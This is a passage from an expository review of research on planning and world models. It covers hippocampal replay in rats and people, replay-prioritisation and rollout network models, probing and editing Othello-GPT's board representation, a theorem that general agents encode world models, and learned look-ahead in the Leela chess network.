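In Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, the home well was both the rat's next destination and the place where it had most often found food. In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) designed a task to separate the two. Four rats ran an eight-arm maze in which one arm gave a large reward. A rat had to find that arm and keep returning to it until, after 4 to 15 rewards, the experimenters moved the reward to another arm without a signal. Before each choice, the rat had to hold its nose in a port for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it plenty of time to plan.

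While the rats were searching for a new goal, about 20% of their replays of distant places before a choice were of the previous goal, compared with the 12.5% expected from an even spread over the eight arms. Replay of the arm the rat was about to enter was only slightly above chance, and not in every animal. This pattern hardly changed once the rats were reliably returning to the new goal. Many choices had no replay of the chosen arm before them, and errors did not follow a lack of such replay. Two of the four rats replayed the arm they were about to enter more often before errors than before correct choices.

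Gillespie and colleagues also checked whether replaying an old goal might warn a rat not to go back there. Replay might have served this purpose in an experiment described by Ólafsdóttir and colleagues, in which rats that had been shocked at one end of a track replayed the path towards that end just before turning away from it. But the rats in the eight-arm maze were neither more nor less likely to visit the old goal after replaying it. They stopped going there within a few trials, while the extra replay lasted through at least two further changes of goal. Apart from old goals, the rats tended to replay arms they had not visited for some time.

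These results are more consistent with replay maintaining memories than with it guiding the next choice. Replay of the current goal also increased as a rat collected more rewards there. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats were repeatedly rewarded at the home well, so the sequences leading there in the 2013 study may reflect past reward rather than planning. But past reward doesn't easily explain the trials on which their rats went somewhere else and the sequences matched that path instead.

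The tasks also differed in how much a plan would help. In the open arena, a rat had to find a new route every time. In the eight-arm maze, a well-trained rat only had to remember one arm and go there, and while it was still searching, it had no known goal to plan for. The result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that replay before a choice always represents the available options, but rats could still use replay to plan when they have to work out a route.

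A 2023 study of rats avoiding shocks, *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, reached a similar conclusion to Gillespie's. Nearly all replays occurred at the main reward site, where the experimenters kept the rat for 10 seconds after each trial. Only two of the four rats had any replays just before the arms they had to choose between. On trials where the experimenters had left it no choice of arm, one of those two rats twice replayed a shock arm and then the safe arm, a sequence that would otherwise look like deliberation.

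In people, replay serves both roles at different times. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that replay of possible future paths before a choice was stronger when planning was more useful. After people had learned the outcome and had nothing to decide, replay favoured paths they had visited less often in the recent past, much as in Gillespie's rats.

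Goals also shape activity in the human hippocampus during planning. In *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation*, Crivelli-Decker, Clarke and colleagues (2023) scanned 23 people as they prepared to move through a "zoo" of linked animal pictures. Activity patterns were more alike for two routes that ended at the same goal than for two that began at the same animal and led to different goals. A simple successor representation would predict the reverse, because routes from the same start share their first steps.

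### Interfering with replay

Correlations cannot establish whether replay affects choice, so several teams have disrupted replay directly. In one experiment reviewed by Ólafsdóttir and colleagues, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues trained rats on a W-shaped track. From the middle arm, a rat had to go to the outer arm it had not visited last. From an outer arm, it only had to return to the middle. The researchers detected each ripple as it began and cut it short with an electrical pulse. The rats learned more slowly and chose the wrong outer arm more often, but they had no trouble returning to the middle.

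The impairment was therefore specific to choices that depended on the last trip. But a ripple contains more than replay, and cutting it short may disturb the hippocampus in other ways. The experiment also doesn't distinguish looking ahead from remembering, because a rat that can't recall which arm it came from will choose badly whether or not it imagines the next one.

Experimenters used pulses to interrupt ripples in rats sleeping after training on an eight-arm maze. These rats were slower to learn which arms held food than rats that received the same pulses outside ripples. The rats had no choice to make while they slept, so the interruption impaired learning or memory.

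Two experiments come closer to testing whether the content of the activity matters. In one, Gaetan de Lavilléon and colleagues gave sleeping animals a rewarding pulse of brain stimulation whenever a particular place cell fired. After waking, the animals spent more time in that cell's place field, though they had never been rewarded there. In the other, Igor Gridchyn and colleagues (2020) had rats learn the sites of food in two environments, then silenced the hippocampus when it began to reactivate one of the environments during rest. The rats' memory was worse for that environment than for the other. Together, these experiments are fairly strong evidence that offline activity about a particular place can change what an animal later does there. Neither tested whether replay at a junction changes which way the animal then turns.

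Changing the maze is a gentler intervention. If replay draws on a transition model, it should avoid crossing new walls. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, reanalysed recordings that John Widloski and David Foster had made from rats in a maze whose walls and home location changed between sessions. The replays crossed the current walls less often than they would have crossed the walls of other layouts. The rats' brains had quickly registered the new walls, and replay used that information. A stored habit of running certain paths would not have adapted so quickly. However, the replays may have mostly followed paths the rats had already run since the walls moved.

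Animals may not need the hippocampus for every new route. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can still take new paths to a fixed goal when the hippocampus is not working. If replay is essential to planning, it is probably essential when the goal or layout has recently changed, as in the arena where home moved every day.

### Learning now to choose well later

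Replay could serve both memory and planning, although much of the dispute assumes that it serves only one. The Dyna algorithm shows how, because it replays steps between journeys to correct its stored scores. Replay of this kind would improve later choices but would not predict the very next one.

An animal has limited time for this, so it matters which steps it replays. In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a rule for the best order:

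priority of replaying a step = gain × need

Need is how many times the animal can expect to visit the place where the step begins, with later visits counting for less. Gain is the extra reward it can expect on each visit because the replay changes what it does there. If the replay would not change its behaviour, the gain is zero.

In the four-room maze, for example, the animal in room A scores entering B at 9 and entering C at 6, so it goes to B. Now suppose that we put it in C, where it finds new food worth 10 points, and that it always ends a trip at its first meal. Suppose also that it expects to visit A often, which has a need of 2, and that it rarely visits a distant shed, which has a need of 0.1.

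| Step it could replay | Effect on its scores | Gain | Need | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A into C | C rises from 6 to 10 and now beats B | 10 − 9 = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| From A into B | B stays at 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| From the shed to a better exit | a new choice, worth 5 points more | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The animal should replay the step from A into C first, even though the step in the shed has five times the gain. C's score rises by 4 points, but the gain is only 1 because B was already worth 9.

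The rule also explains why replay runs in both directions. Suppose a corridor leads to A and has another exit. Replaying the step from the corridor into A achieves nothing while the best score in A is still 9. Once the animal has replayed the step from A into C, that score is 10, and the step from the corridor may now be worth replaying. Information about a reward therefore spreads backwards from where the animal found it, which produces reverse replay after a meal. Before a journey, the animal usually has no new information about rewards, so need matters more. Need is highest for the animal's present position and the places it will probably pass through next, so replay tends to run forwards. Mattar and Daw's simulations reproduced both patterns.

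On this account, the same process looks like planning when it happens before a journey and like learning when it happens after one. The rule can also explain some replay unrelated to the next choice, since a former goal has some need if the animal may find food there again. It gives no obvious reason for replay to favour an arm just because the animal hasn't been there lately, as it did in Gillespie's rats. To explain that, one would have to add that memories fade, so refreshing an old one can prevent a future mistake.

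A more basic problem is that an animal cannot know how much a replay will change its behaviour until it has done the replay. The rule is best treated as a standard for what would be worth replaying, which a brain could only approximate. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (Diekmann, Cheng and Piray, 2023) proposes a method that needs less computation. The model picks experiences at random but favours those that are strong and similar to one another, and it temporarily suppresses those just replayed.

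### A network that learns when to imagine

The network that Jensen and colleagues built avoids the problem by learning from experience when imagining a route tends to help. Its 100 recurrent units represent the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in decisions. The network has 20 seconds in a maze of 16 squares to find a hidden reward and then return to it as often as possible from random starting points. At each step it can move to a neighbouring square, which takes 400 milliseconds, or imagine a route, called a "rollout", which takes 120.

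In a rollout, the network picks an imagined action from its policy, predicts which square that action would lead to, and continues from there until it reaches the predicted reward location or has imagined eight actions. It predicts each square using a transition model learned during training. The network then receives the imagined actions as input, along with a signal for whether they reached the goal. This input changes its internal activity, and so what it does next, without changing its weights.

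The researchers built in the ability to run rollouts, but not when to use them. After training on 8 million mazes, the network chose a rollout at about 30% of its steps. To measure the effect, the researchers made it run a fixed number of rollouts just after it had found the reward and then counted how many moves it took to get back. It needed fewer moves with every added rollout, up to at least 15. When they withheld the results of the rollouts, so that the network got only the additional rounds of computation, the benefit was much smaller. (The Sokoban agent also plays better with extra time to think, though nobody gave it a separate routine for imagining moves.)

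A single rollout made the network more likely to take the first imagined action if the rollout reached the goal and less likely if it did not, as one would expect of an evaluation. The network also collected fewer rewards when the researchers prevented rollouts, or kept the number the same but shuffled their timing. It therefore forms plans, evaluates them and acts on the result, which meets all three requirements for planning. Because it can run several rollouts before moving, it can also search.

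Ninety-four people played the same game online. They thought for longer when they were far from the goal and before their first move after being put in a new place. The network also ran more rollouts in those situations. To compare the network with people move by move, the researchers made it follow each person's path and recorded how likely it was to run a rollout at each point. This likelihood had a correlation of 0.19 with the person's thinking time, while distance from the goal had a correlation of 0.27. When the researchers controlled for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.07, which is reliably above zero but accounts for only about half a per cent of the variation in thinking time.

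The comparison with rats used recordings from 37 sessions in the maze with changing walls, with 187 to 333 neurons in each session. The rats had to return to a known home well from wells they had found by searching. When a replay reached home without crossing a wall, its first step matched the rat's next step more often than when a replay failed. The researchers found no such difference on trials where the rats did not know where the next reward was.

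A rat that already knows the way might both replay it and take it, which would also explain this result. To test this, Jensen and colleagues looked at trials with at least three replays in a row before the rat moved. If each replay improves the rat's policy, as rollouts do in the network, later replays should reach home more often than earlier ones. They did, though the evidence was clearer for the third replay (p = 0.009) than for the second (p = 0.068). The comparison would be distorted if rats stopped replaying once they found a good route, but they had little reason to stop early because they had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway.

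Jensen and colleagues predict that a replay that goes better than expected should shift prefrontal activity towards the replayed action, and that a worse one should shift it away. Simultaneous recordings from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex could test this. A more decisive experiment would interrupt a rat's replays of one route at a junction, leave its replays of the other alone, and check whether its choice changes as predicted.

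## Models of a game's state and rules inside trained networks

Recordings from a rat's hippocampus can indicate which place its brain is representing, but nobody can yet change one fact in that representation, such as which well holds the chocolate, without changing the rest. Researchers can do almost exactly this in a trained network. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small network of the same general type as the language models behind chatbots. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it a board or the rules.

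Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Because a disc can change colour many times in a game, a list of moves shows directly which squares are full, but not which player holds them.

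The network received each game as a string of up to 60 symbols, one for each square outside the centre, and learned to predict the next symbol. Nothing in the symbols indicated that C4 lies next to B4. For the main training set, Li and colleagues generated 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random. These games contained no strategy to imitate, so the network could do no better than learn which moves were legal. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A second version learned from only about 140,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal about 5% of the time.

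To test whether the network had memorised its games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the error rate on ordinary games was still 0.02%.

### Finding the board and changing it

Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each square to predict from the network's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than the same probes on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer. On the untrained network they were wrong about 26% of the time, which suggests that these more powerful probes weren't working out the board themselves from traces of the moves.

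To find out whether the network used this information, the team edited it. They picked a square with, say, a white disc and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They had to repeat the edit at several successive layers, because later layers partly restored the original colour from information that the first edit had missed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board allowed ten legal moves, they counted the illegal moves among the network's top ten predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

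In 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game, the edited network's predictions for the altered board had an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the average was 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. The network cannot have learned which moves usually follow these impossible boards, so it must have been working out legal moves from its internal record of the squares.

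Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares mattered to each prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned to imitate people trying to win.

### Mine, yours or empty

The earlier probes had to be complicated only because they classified each square as black, white or empty. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with only about 75% for linear probes that used the color labels.

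The difference arises because the turn changes after every move, so any direction in the network's activations for "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe for "black" would need reversed weights on every other move, but its weights are fixed. Representing the discs as "mine" and "yours" also suits the task, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues take the episode as a warning that a probe may fail only because researchers assumed the network represents the board in the same terms they do.

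Editing also became simpler, because adding a probe's direction for a square to the activations was enough to change which player held it. This edit reduced the average number of errors in the network's predictions from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

The network apparently uses both its internal board and shortcuts to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which all 64 squares became readable with the layer at which the predicted moves became correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer. Near the end of a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut based on a few features of an empty square may be enough. Yet editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predictions as intended, with 0.11 errors against 1.99.

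### Other networks, and the rules inside them

All of this evidence came from one small model design and depended on probes. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) therefore trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. When trained on only 2,000 random games, the models made illegal top predictions between about a third and three quarters of the time. With the full set of games, every model did so less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text often made a model worse at Othello.

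Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear mapping from one model's internal states to another's, rather than probing for each square. The models had learned highly similar board features, in some cases even when the method had no matched examples to learn from, so the original result is unlikely to be a quirk of one network. But models may use similar features differently, and the mapping does not test how a model uses them. The models also did worse when they had to produce two moves in a row. Even with the full set of random games, 2.8% to 6.2% of these predictions were wrong.

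Researchers have also begun to find out how Othello-GPT gets from the board to a legal move. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to describe each unit by a short set of rules about the board. For example, a unit might become active when one square is empty, the next square along a diagonal is "yours" and the one after that is "mine", which makes a move to the empty square legal. In layer 5 of the network's eight layers (numbered from zero), such rules explained most of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 units.

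The team then switched off the units whose rules matched one pattern, and compared positions where that pattern made a move legal with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of the second. The units therefore help to do what their rules describe, but the network usually still gave the move some probability without them, so other mechanisms must contribute.

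Similar rules help the network work out the state of the board. Singh and colleagues mention a unit, found in earlier work, whose rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. This rule is a guess, since it does not check who holds the discs, and the network would have to combine many such guesses to get the board right. However, Singh and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Maar that found circuits which carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board and do not follow simple rules.

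### One list of moves, two boards

In ordinary Othello, a list of moves always leads to the same board, so it is hard to separate what a network represents about the squares from what it has learned about the rules. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) separated them by training networks on pairs of games with different rules. Under the usual rules, every disc in a trapped line changes colour, but in one variant only the two at the ends do. The same moves are often legal in both games for some time, even as they produce increasingly different boards.

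A network trained on two games mostly used one shared representation of the board. When Chawla and colleagues used probes trained on one game to edit the board representation in the other, the edits worked nearly as well as those made with that game's own probes. In another experiment, two games had the same rules but different symbols for the squares, and the network learned much the same internal layout for both. Its directions for the two boards looked unrelated at first, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where identical directions score 1. After a single rotation at each layer, the similarity was 0.98, whereas the same procedure gave 0.68 for random directions.

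The choice between rules depended on a small separate circuit in the middle of the network, which was most active for squares where the two games differed. Chawla and colleagues tested it on sequences of moves that were legal under both sets of rules, and measured the probability the network assigned to next moves that only one game allowed. Before any intervention, 48% of this probability went to moves allowed by the usual rules. Pushing the circuit one way raised this share to 68%, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 1%. Doing the same to a neighbouring component had no effect.

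The network did not always represent both boards. In a third variant, players remove trapped discs from the board, and very few games still fit both these rules and the usual ones after the first dozen moves. When Chawla and colleagues gave the network one of the rare longer move lists that fit both, probes read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. Representing a second board would almost never have improved a prediction during training, so training did little to favor it.

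### A board that is good for one job

These findings are compatible with the sceptical view that the network has no real model of the game, only a large collection of local rules that happen to work together. The most serious evidence for this view comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They argue that a network that has learned how a domain works should use that knowledge when it learns something new from a few examples, as physicists use Newton's laws for problems other than planetary orbits.

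In their main example, they trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers in each of five samples of solar systems. The five formulas were nonsensical and all different. A comparison model that received the planets' true masses and positions recovered Newton's law of gravitation every time.

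For Othello, Vafa and colleagues created many small tasks, each giving every possible board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1. They trained networks further on a few labelled lists of moves, then had them label new lists. A network that used the board to learn the labels should give the same label to two lists that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards. On the first measure, where 1 is perfect, a network of Othello-GPT's type that had already been trained on Othello scored 0.70, and an otherwise identical network that had never seen Othello before these tasks scored 0.71. On the second measure, the network already trained on Othello did worse, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. Other types of network improved on the first measure after learning Othello, but they also got worse on the second.

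The networks tended to mistakenly treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained one type of network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The network had recovered "enough of" the board for its original training task. Vafa and colleagues connect this with earlier work that describes Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics".

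The editing experiments count against the version of this criticism in which local rules lead straight from lists of moves to predictions. Editing one square made the network's predicted legal moves match the altered board, even when no game could reach that board. Under such rules there would be no record of a square to edit, so the network must have a shared record of the squares that many predictions use.

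Local rules could still write and read that record, and the units that Singh and colleagues describe seem to do both. A single board and a bag of heuristics are therefore compatible. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that simple heuristics and more general mechanisms commonly coexist in one network. They also discuss a standard for when an internal feature represents something, which requires that the feature have a causal role in the relevant behaviour and that the system exploit it in a way that explains the system's success. Othello-GPT represents the board by this standard, but the edits don't show whether it has a compact general rule for updating the board.

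The editing experiments also don't answer the complaint about new tasks, because they measured only whether the legal moves change. Probes can read every square, so the network contains the information needed to tell, for example, who has more discs. But Vafa and colleagues found no tendency for networks to use this information when learning from a few examples. This was a demanding test, since even Nanda and colleagues' probes needed around 100,000 examples before they converged. Vafa and colleagues also used new networks, which may have tracked the board less well than Othello-GPT. In one passage they report that about 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal, and in another that nearly 100% were.

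### How far the board is decoupled

The network's representation of the board has considerable response breadth within the game, because a disc on one square can affect the legality of moves in several directions, and which moves it affects depends on the other squares. For this network, the edits also answer the objection to Sterelny's vervet example that what looks like one state might really be several. Adding the same direction to the activations changed which player the network represented as holding a square in many different positions, and its predictions changed as each position required, which would not happen if the network had only a set of separate patterns, each tied to one move.

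There is much less evidence that these networks use the board for anything besides predicting legal moves. Sterelny refused to call a rat's causal knowledge decoupled because rats had been shown to use it only for pressing levers, and one could say the same of a board used only to predict legal moves. Papineau's criterion requires a change of motivation, which a network with only one task cannot have. The championship network used the board differently from the one trained on random games, but these were separate networks. MetaOthello comes closer because a single board works with two sets of rules, but the signal that selects the rules indicates a fact, namely which game is in progress, rather than a goal.

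The network's representation of the board is only partly independent of the stimulus. The network never receives the colour of a square as input, but at every step it receives the whole list of moves, which fully determines the board. The representation is therefore cued, in Gärdenfors's terms, and belongs at the second of Danón's four grades because it goes beyond the input but depends on a cue. The network's handling of boards that could never occur does not place it at the fourth grade, because the researchers introduced those boards. None of these experiments shows the network representing, on its own, a board that the game has not yet reached.

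### From states to transitions

Chawla and colleagues specify that by "world model" they mean a state representation, not the transition model a planner would need. The distinction is easy to miss because, as Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, the term is still loosely defined and researchers apply it to everything from video generators to simulators.

Othello-GPT has some information about transitions. Nanda and colleagues found that it represents which discs the latest move turned over, and that removing this signal changes its predictions. It must also distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and a move is legal only if it would turn over at least one disc. But it is only known to track discs turned over by moves already played. To recognise a legal move, it needs to find only one line of trapped discs and can ignore how the rest of the board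 would look afterwards.

Some researchers have doubted that an intelligent agent needs a transition model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* that the world is its own best model. On his view, intelligent behaviour can emerge from constant interaction between perception and action, without an explicit internal representation. The agent does not have to predict whether a door will open if it can push the door and see. It also avoids the work of learning and using a model, and the errors the model would introduce.

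In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set out to prove that a sufficiently capable agent must have a world model. Their theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and then chooses its actions. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change.

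Two numbers describe how capable the agent is. Its failure rate, d, is the largest fraction by which its success rate may fall short of the best possible agent's. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with d = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps the agent must complete in order, so "go to D, return to A, then go to C" has a depth of 3. Goals can also offer a choice, such as "do this sequence or that one".

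Suppose an agent has a failure rate of at most d on all goals up to depth n, where n is greater than 1. Then its policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability P in the environment, and the error of each estimate is limited:

|estimated P − true P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ]

For example, suppose a door opens on half of all attempts, so P = 0.5, and the agent has d = 0.1 and n = 51. The numerator is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the denominator is 50 × 0.9 = 45. The square root of 0.5/45 is about 0.105, so someone who knew only the agent's policy could place the probability between about 0.4 and 0.6.

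| True probability P | Failure rate d | Goal depth n | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 51 | 0.316 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.021 |

Even an agent that can pursue goals 501 steps deep only a tenth as well as the best possible agent must have a fairly accurate model encoded in its policy. Rare events are a partial exception. In the last row, the limit is about twice the event's probability, so the agent may be badly wrong about how often the event happens, or whether it happens at all.

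### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof has the agent choose between two goals, somewhat like choosing between two bets. Suppose the sticking door is the one from A to B in the four-room maze. The agent must try the door 50 times, returning to A after each attempt. At the start, it must commit to one of two goals: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. Its choice of action reveals which goal it chose.

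When r is 10, a sensible agent bets on "more than 10", and when r is 40 it bets on "at most 40". Raising r one step at a time reveals where it switches. A perfect agent switches when r reaches the median number of successes, which is P × 51 rounded down. That is 25 for P = 0.5 and 40 for P = 0.8. An observer who sees the agent switch at 25 can conclude that the door opens about half the time, and can estimate the success rate of every other action in every other room the same way.

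An imperfect agent may switch bets slightly too early or too late, because the two bets are almost equally good near the switching point. At r = 24, the better bet wins about 56% of the time and the worse one 44%, so choosing the worse one reduces the chance of winning by about a fifth. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 cannot make that mistake, but one with a failure rate of 0.3 can, so the second agent's choices give a less precise estimate.

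The bets also show why consulting the world as one goes along does not help. The agent can see where it is at every step, as Brooks would want, but it must choose a bet before it sees how the attempts turn out. It can choose well in general only if its policy already reflects how often the door opens.

Richens and colleagues tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the conditions of the theorem did not hold. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents could handle deeper goals. This suggests the result does not depend on near-perfect competence, at least in a small environment.

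### Agents that care only about the next step

For n = 1, the denominator is zero, so the formula sets no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove separately that if an agent pursues only outcomes that must follow immediately from its first action, it can be optimal even though its policy gives no information about the size of any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to produce the outcome. For example, it will push the left door whether the left and right doors open 90% and 20% of the time or 60% and 50%.

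This result is compatible with much of what Brooks had in mind. A robot that avoids whatever obstacle is in front of it, or the idealised ant that carries off anything smelling of oleic acid, needs no record of how likely its actions are to succeed. The theorem also does not cover an agent that can take many steps towards one fixed goal but cannot pursue any other. The model-free chooser in the four-room maze can do without a transition model because its only task is to reach the food. Nor does the theorem cover Othello-GPT, which receives no goals and is trained only to predict the next move.

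The proof uses only a small set of either-or goals, not every goal up to depth n. But the agent has to handle these goals without practising each one first, so an agent that learned by trial and error after receiving each new goal would not meet the condition at first.

### What the theorem leaves open

A policy determines the transition probabilities in the sense that an outsider could calculate them from the agent's choices, but the agent need not have stored them in a separate form. For example, an enormous table could list the right action for every goal and every history. The either-or method would extract an accurate transition model from this table, even though its entries contain only actions, not predictions. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan.

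No real agent could store such a table for goals 50 steps deep. A network of limited size might well generate the right choices by predicting outcomes, but the proof does not show this. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment. Richens and colleagues do not know what an agent would have to learn if parts of that state were hidden, as they normally are for a jay or a rat.

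The theorem therefore contradicts Brooks if he meant that a capable, general agent does not need information about how the world responds to its actions. It is compatible with the more practical claim that an engineer need not build a separate model into a robot, or that the robot need not use one before it moves. An agent trained on enough different goals, with no explicit model, could learn a policy that satisfies the theorem. Richens and colleagues would say that such an agent has learned a model anyway, and Brooks could reply that it behaves intelligently without using it as a model.

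Behaviour alone cannot show whether a network plans, because a lookup table and a planner could make identical choices. Unlike the table, a planner must at some point represent the result of a move before making it, and changing that representation should change its choice. Researchers have looked for such representations in networks that play chess and Sokoban.

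## Looking ahead in a chess network

Othello-GPT represents the current board. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, provides evidence that a trained network can also represent future moves. The program normally searches a tree of possible continuations, using a neural network to select moves to explore and estimate who is winning. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search.

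Without the search, any look-ahead has to happen inside the network. The policy network receives one position, passes it once through 15 layers, and outputs a probability for each legal move. It cannot try a move and examine the resulting position, or run longer on a difficult one. Even so, a bot that used only a Leela policy network reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs. The network has 109 million weights, so it might play this well just by having learned many rules of thumb, such as that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually well placed.

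### One set of activations per square

Leela's network is a transformer, like the networks behind chatbots, but it processes the 64 squares of a chessboard instead of a string of words. Each square has its own 768 activations in every layer. Each layer also has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. A head gives each of the 4,096 pairs of squares a weight that determines how much one square's activations draw on the other's.

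At the end, the network scores each move using only the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues guessed that if the network represents later moves at all, it also stores them on the squares of those moves.

They then needed positions in which simple heuristics would fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line for both sides. As a stand-in for simple heuristics, they used a much smaller Leela network with 390,000 weights. They kept only puzzles in which this network gave each of the solver's moves at most 10% probability and the large network gave each at least 50%. The opponent's reply also had to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

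This filter removes easy puzzles, but the large network may simply have better heuristics than the small one. The sample is also unusual. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, mostly because the solver sacrifices a piece there.

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only legal reply is to capture it with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. Chess players call this a mate in two, but Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move.

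### Swapping in activity from another board

The main method, activation patching, tests whether the network's choice of move depends on information stored in a particular place. The researchers make a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that turns the winning move into a bad one. They pick a change that strongly affects the large network's choice but hardly affects the small network's. They run the large network on both boards, then rerun it on the original board, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the winning move becomes much less likely, the original activations for that square held information the network depended on.

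In the knight puzzle, the two boards differed only on h6, so swapping the activations of that square mattered most in the early layers. In the late layers g6 mattered most, since the network scores the knight's move partly from that square. In the middle layers the most important square was h4, where the rook will give mate two turns later. The two boards are identical at h4, so the network must have carried information there from elsewhere.

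Across all the puzzles, swapping the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. For comparison, the researchers took the most affected of the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the first move's target. The average for these was only 0.55. If p is the probability of the right move, then

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

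so a drop of 1.88 divides the odds by about 6.6. How much that changes the probability depends on where it started.

| Drop in log odds | Right move starts at 50% | Right move starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 37% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 47% |
| 1.88 | 13% | 38% |

### From the rook's square back to the knight's

If the network uses the rook's mate to choose the knight's move, information has to get from h4 to g6. When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, head L12H12 had by far the largest effect. In about 30% of the puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

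Setting this single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. The single weight's effect is striking because the whole network has about 1.5 million such weights. It was smaller in most puzzles, which suggests that the information can also get back by other routes.

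Other heads seem to help compute what the later move would achieve. The researchers found 78 whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, they stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of that move's target square. This lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. These heads may provide part of a transition model, since they help determine what a piece could do from a square it has not reached.

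Finally, the team trained a probe to read the third move from the network's activations. Given the first move's target square, the probe predicts the third move's target square, then uses that to predict the square the piece will leave. Its accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. The high accuracy depends partly on the choice of puzzles, each of which has a single best line that the network can find.

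In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar route in a newer Leela network by a different method. They broke its activity into thousands of features and suppressed these one at a time to see what each affected. In a puzzle with the same knight sacrifice and rook mate, a group of features for a rook attack became active at h4, and later features passed this information to g6.

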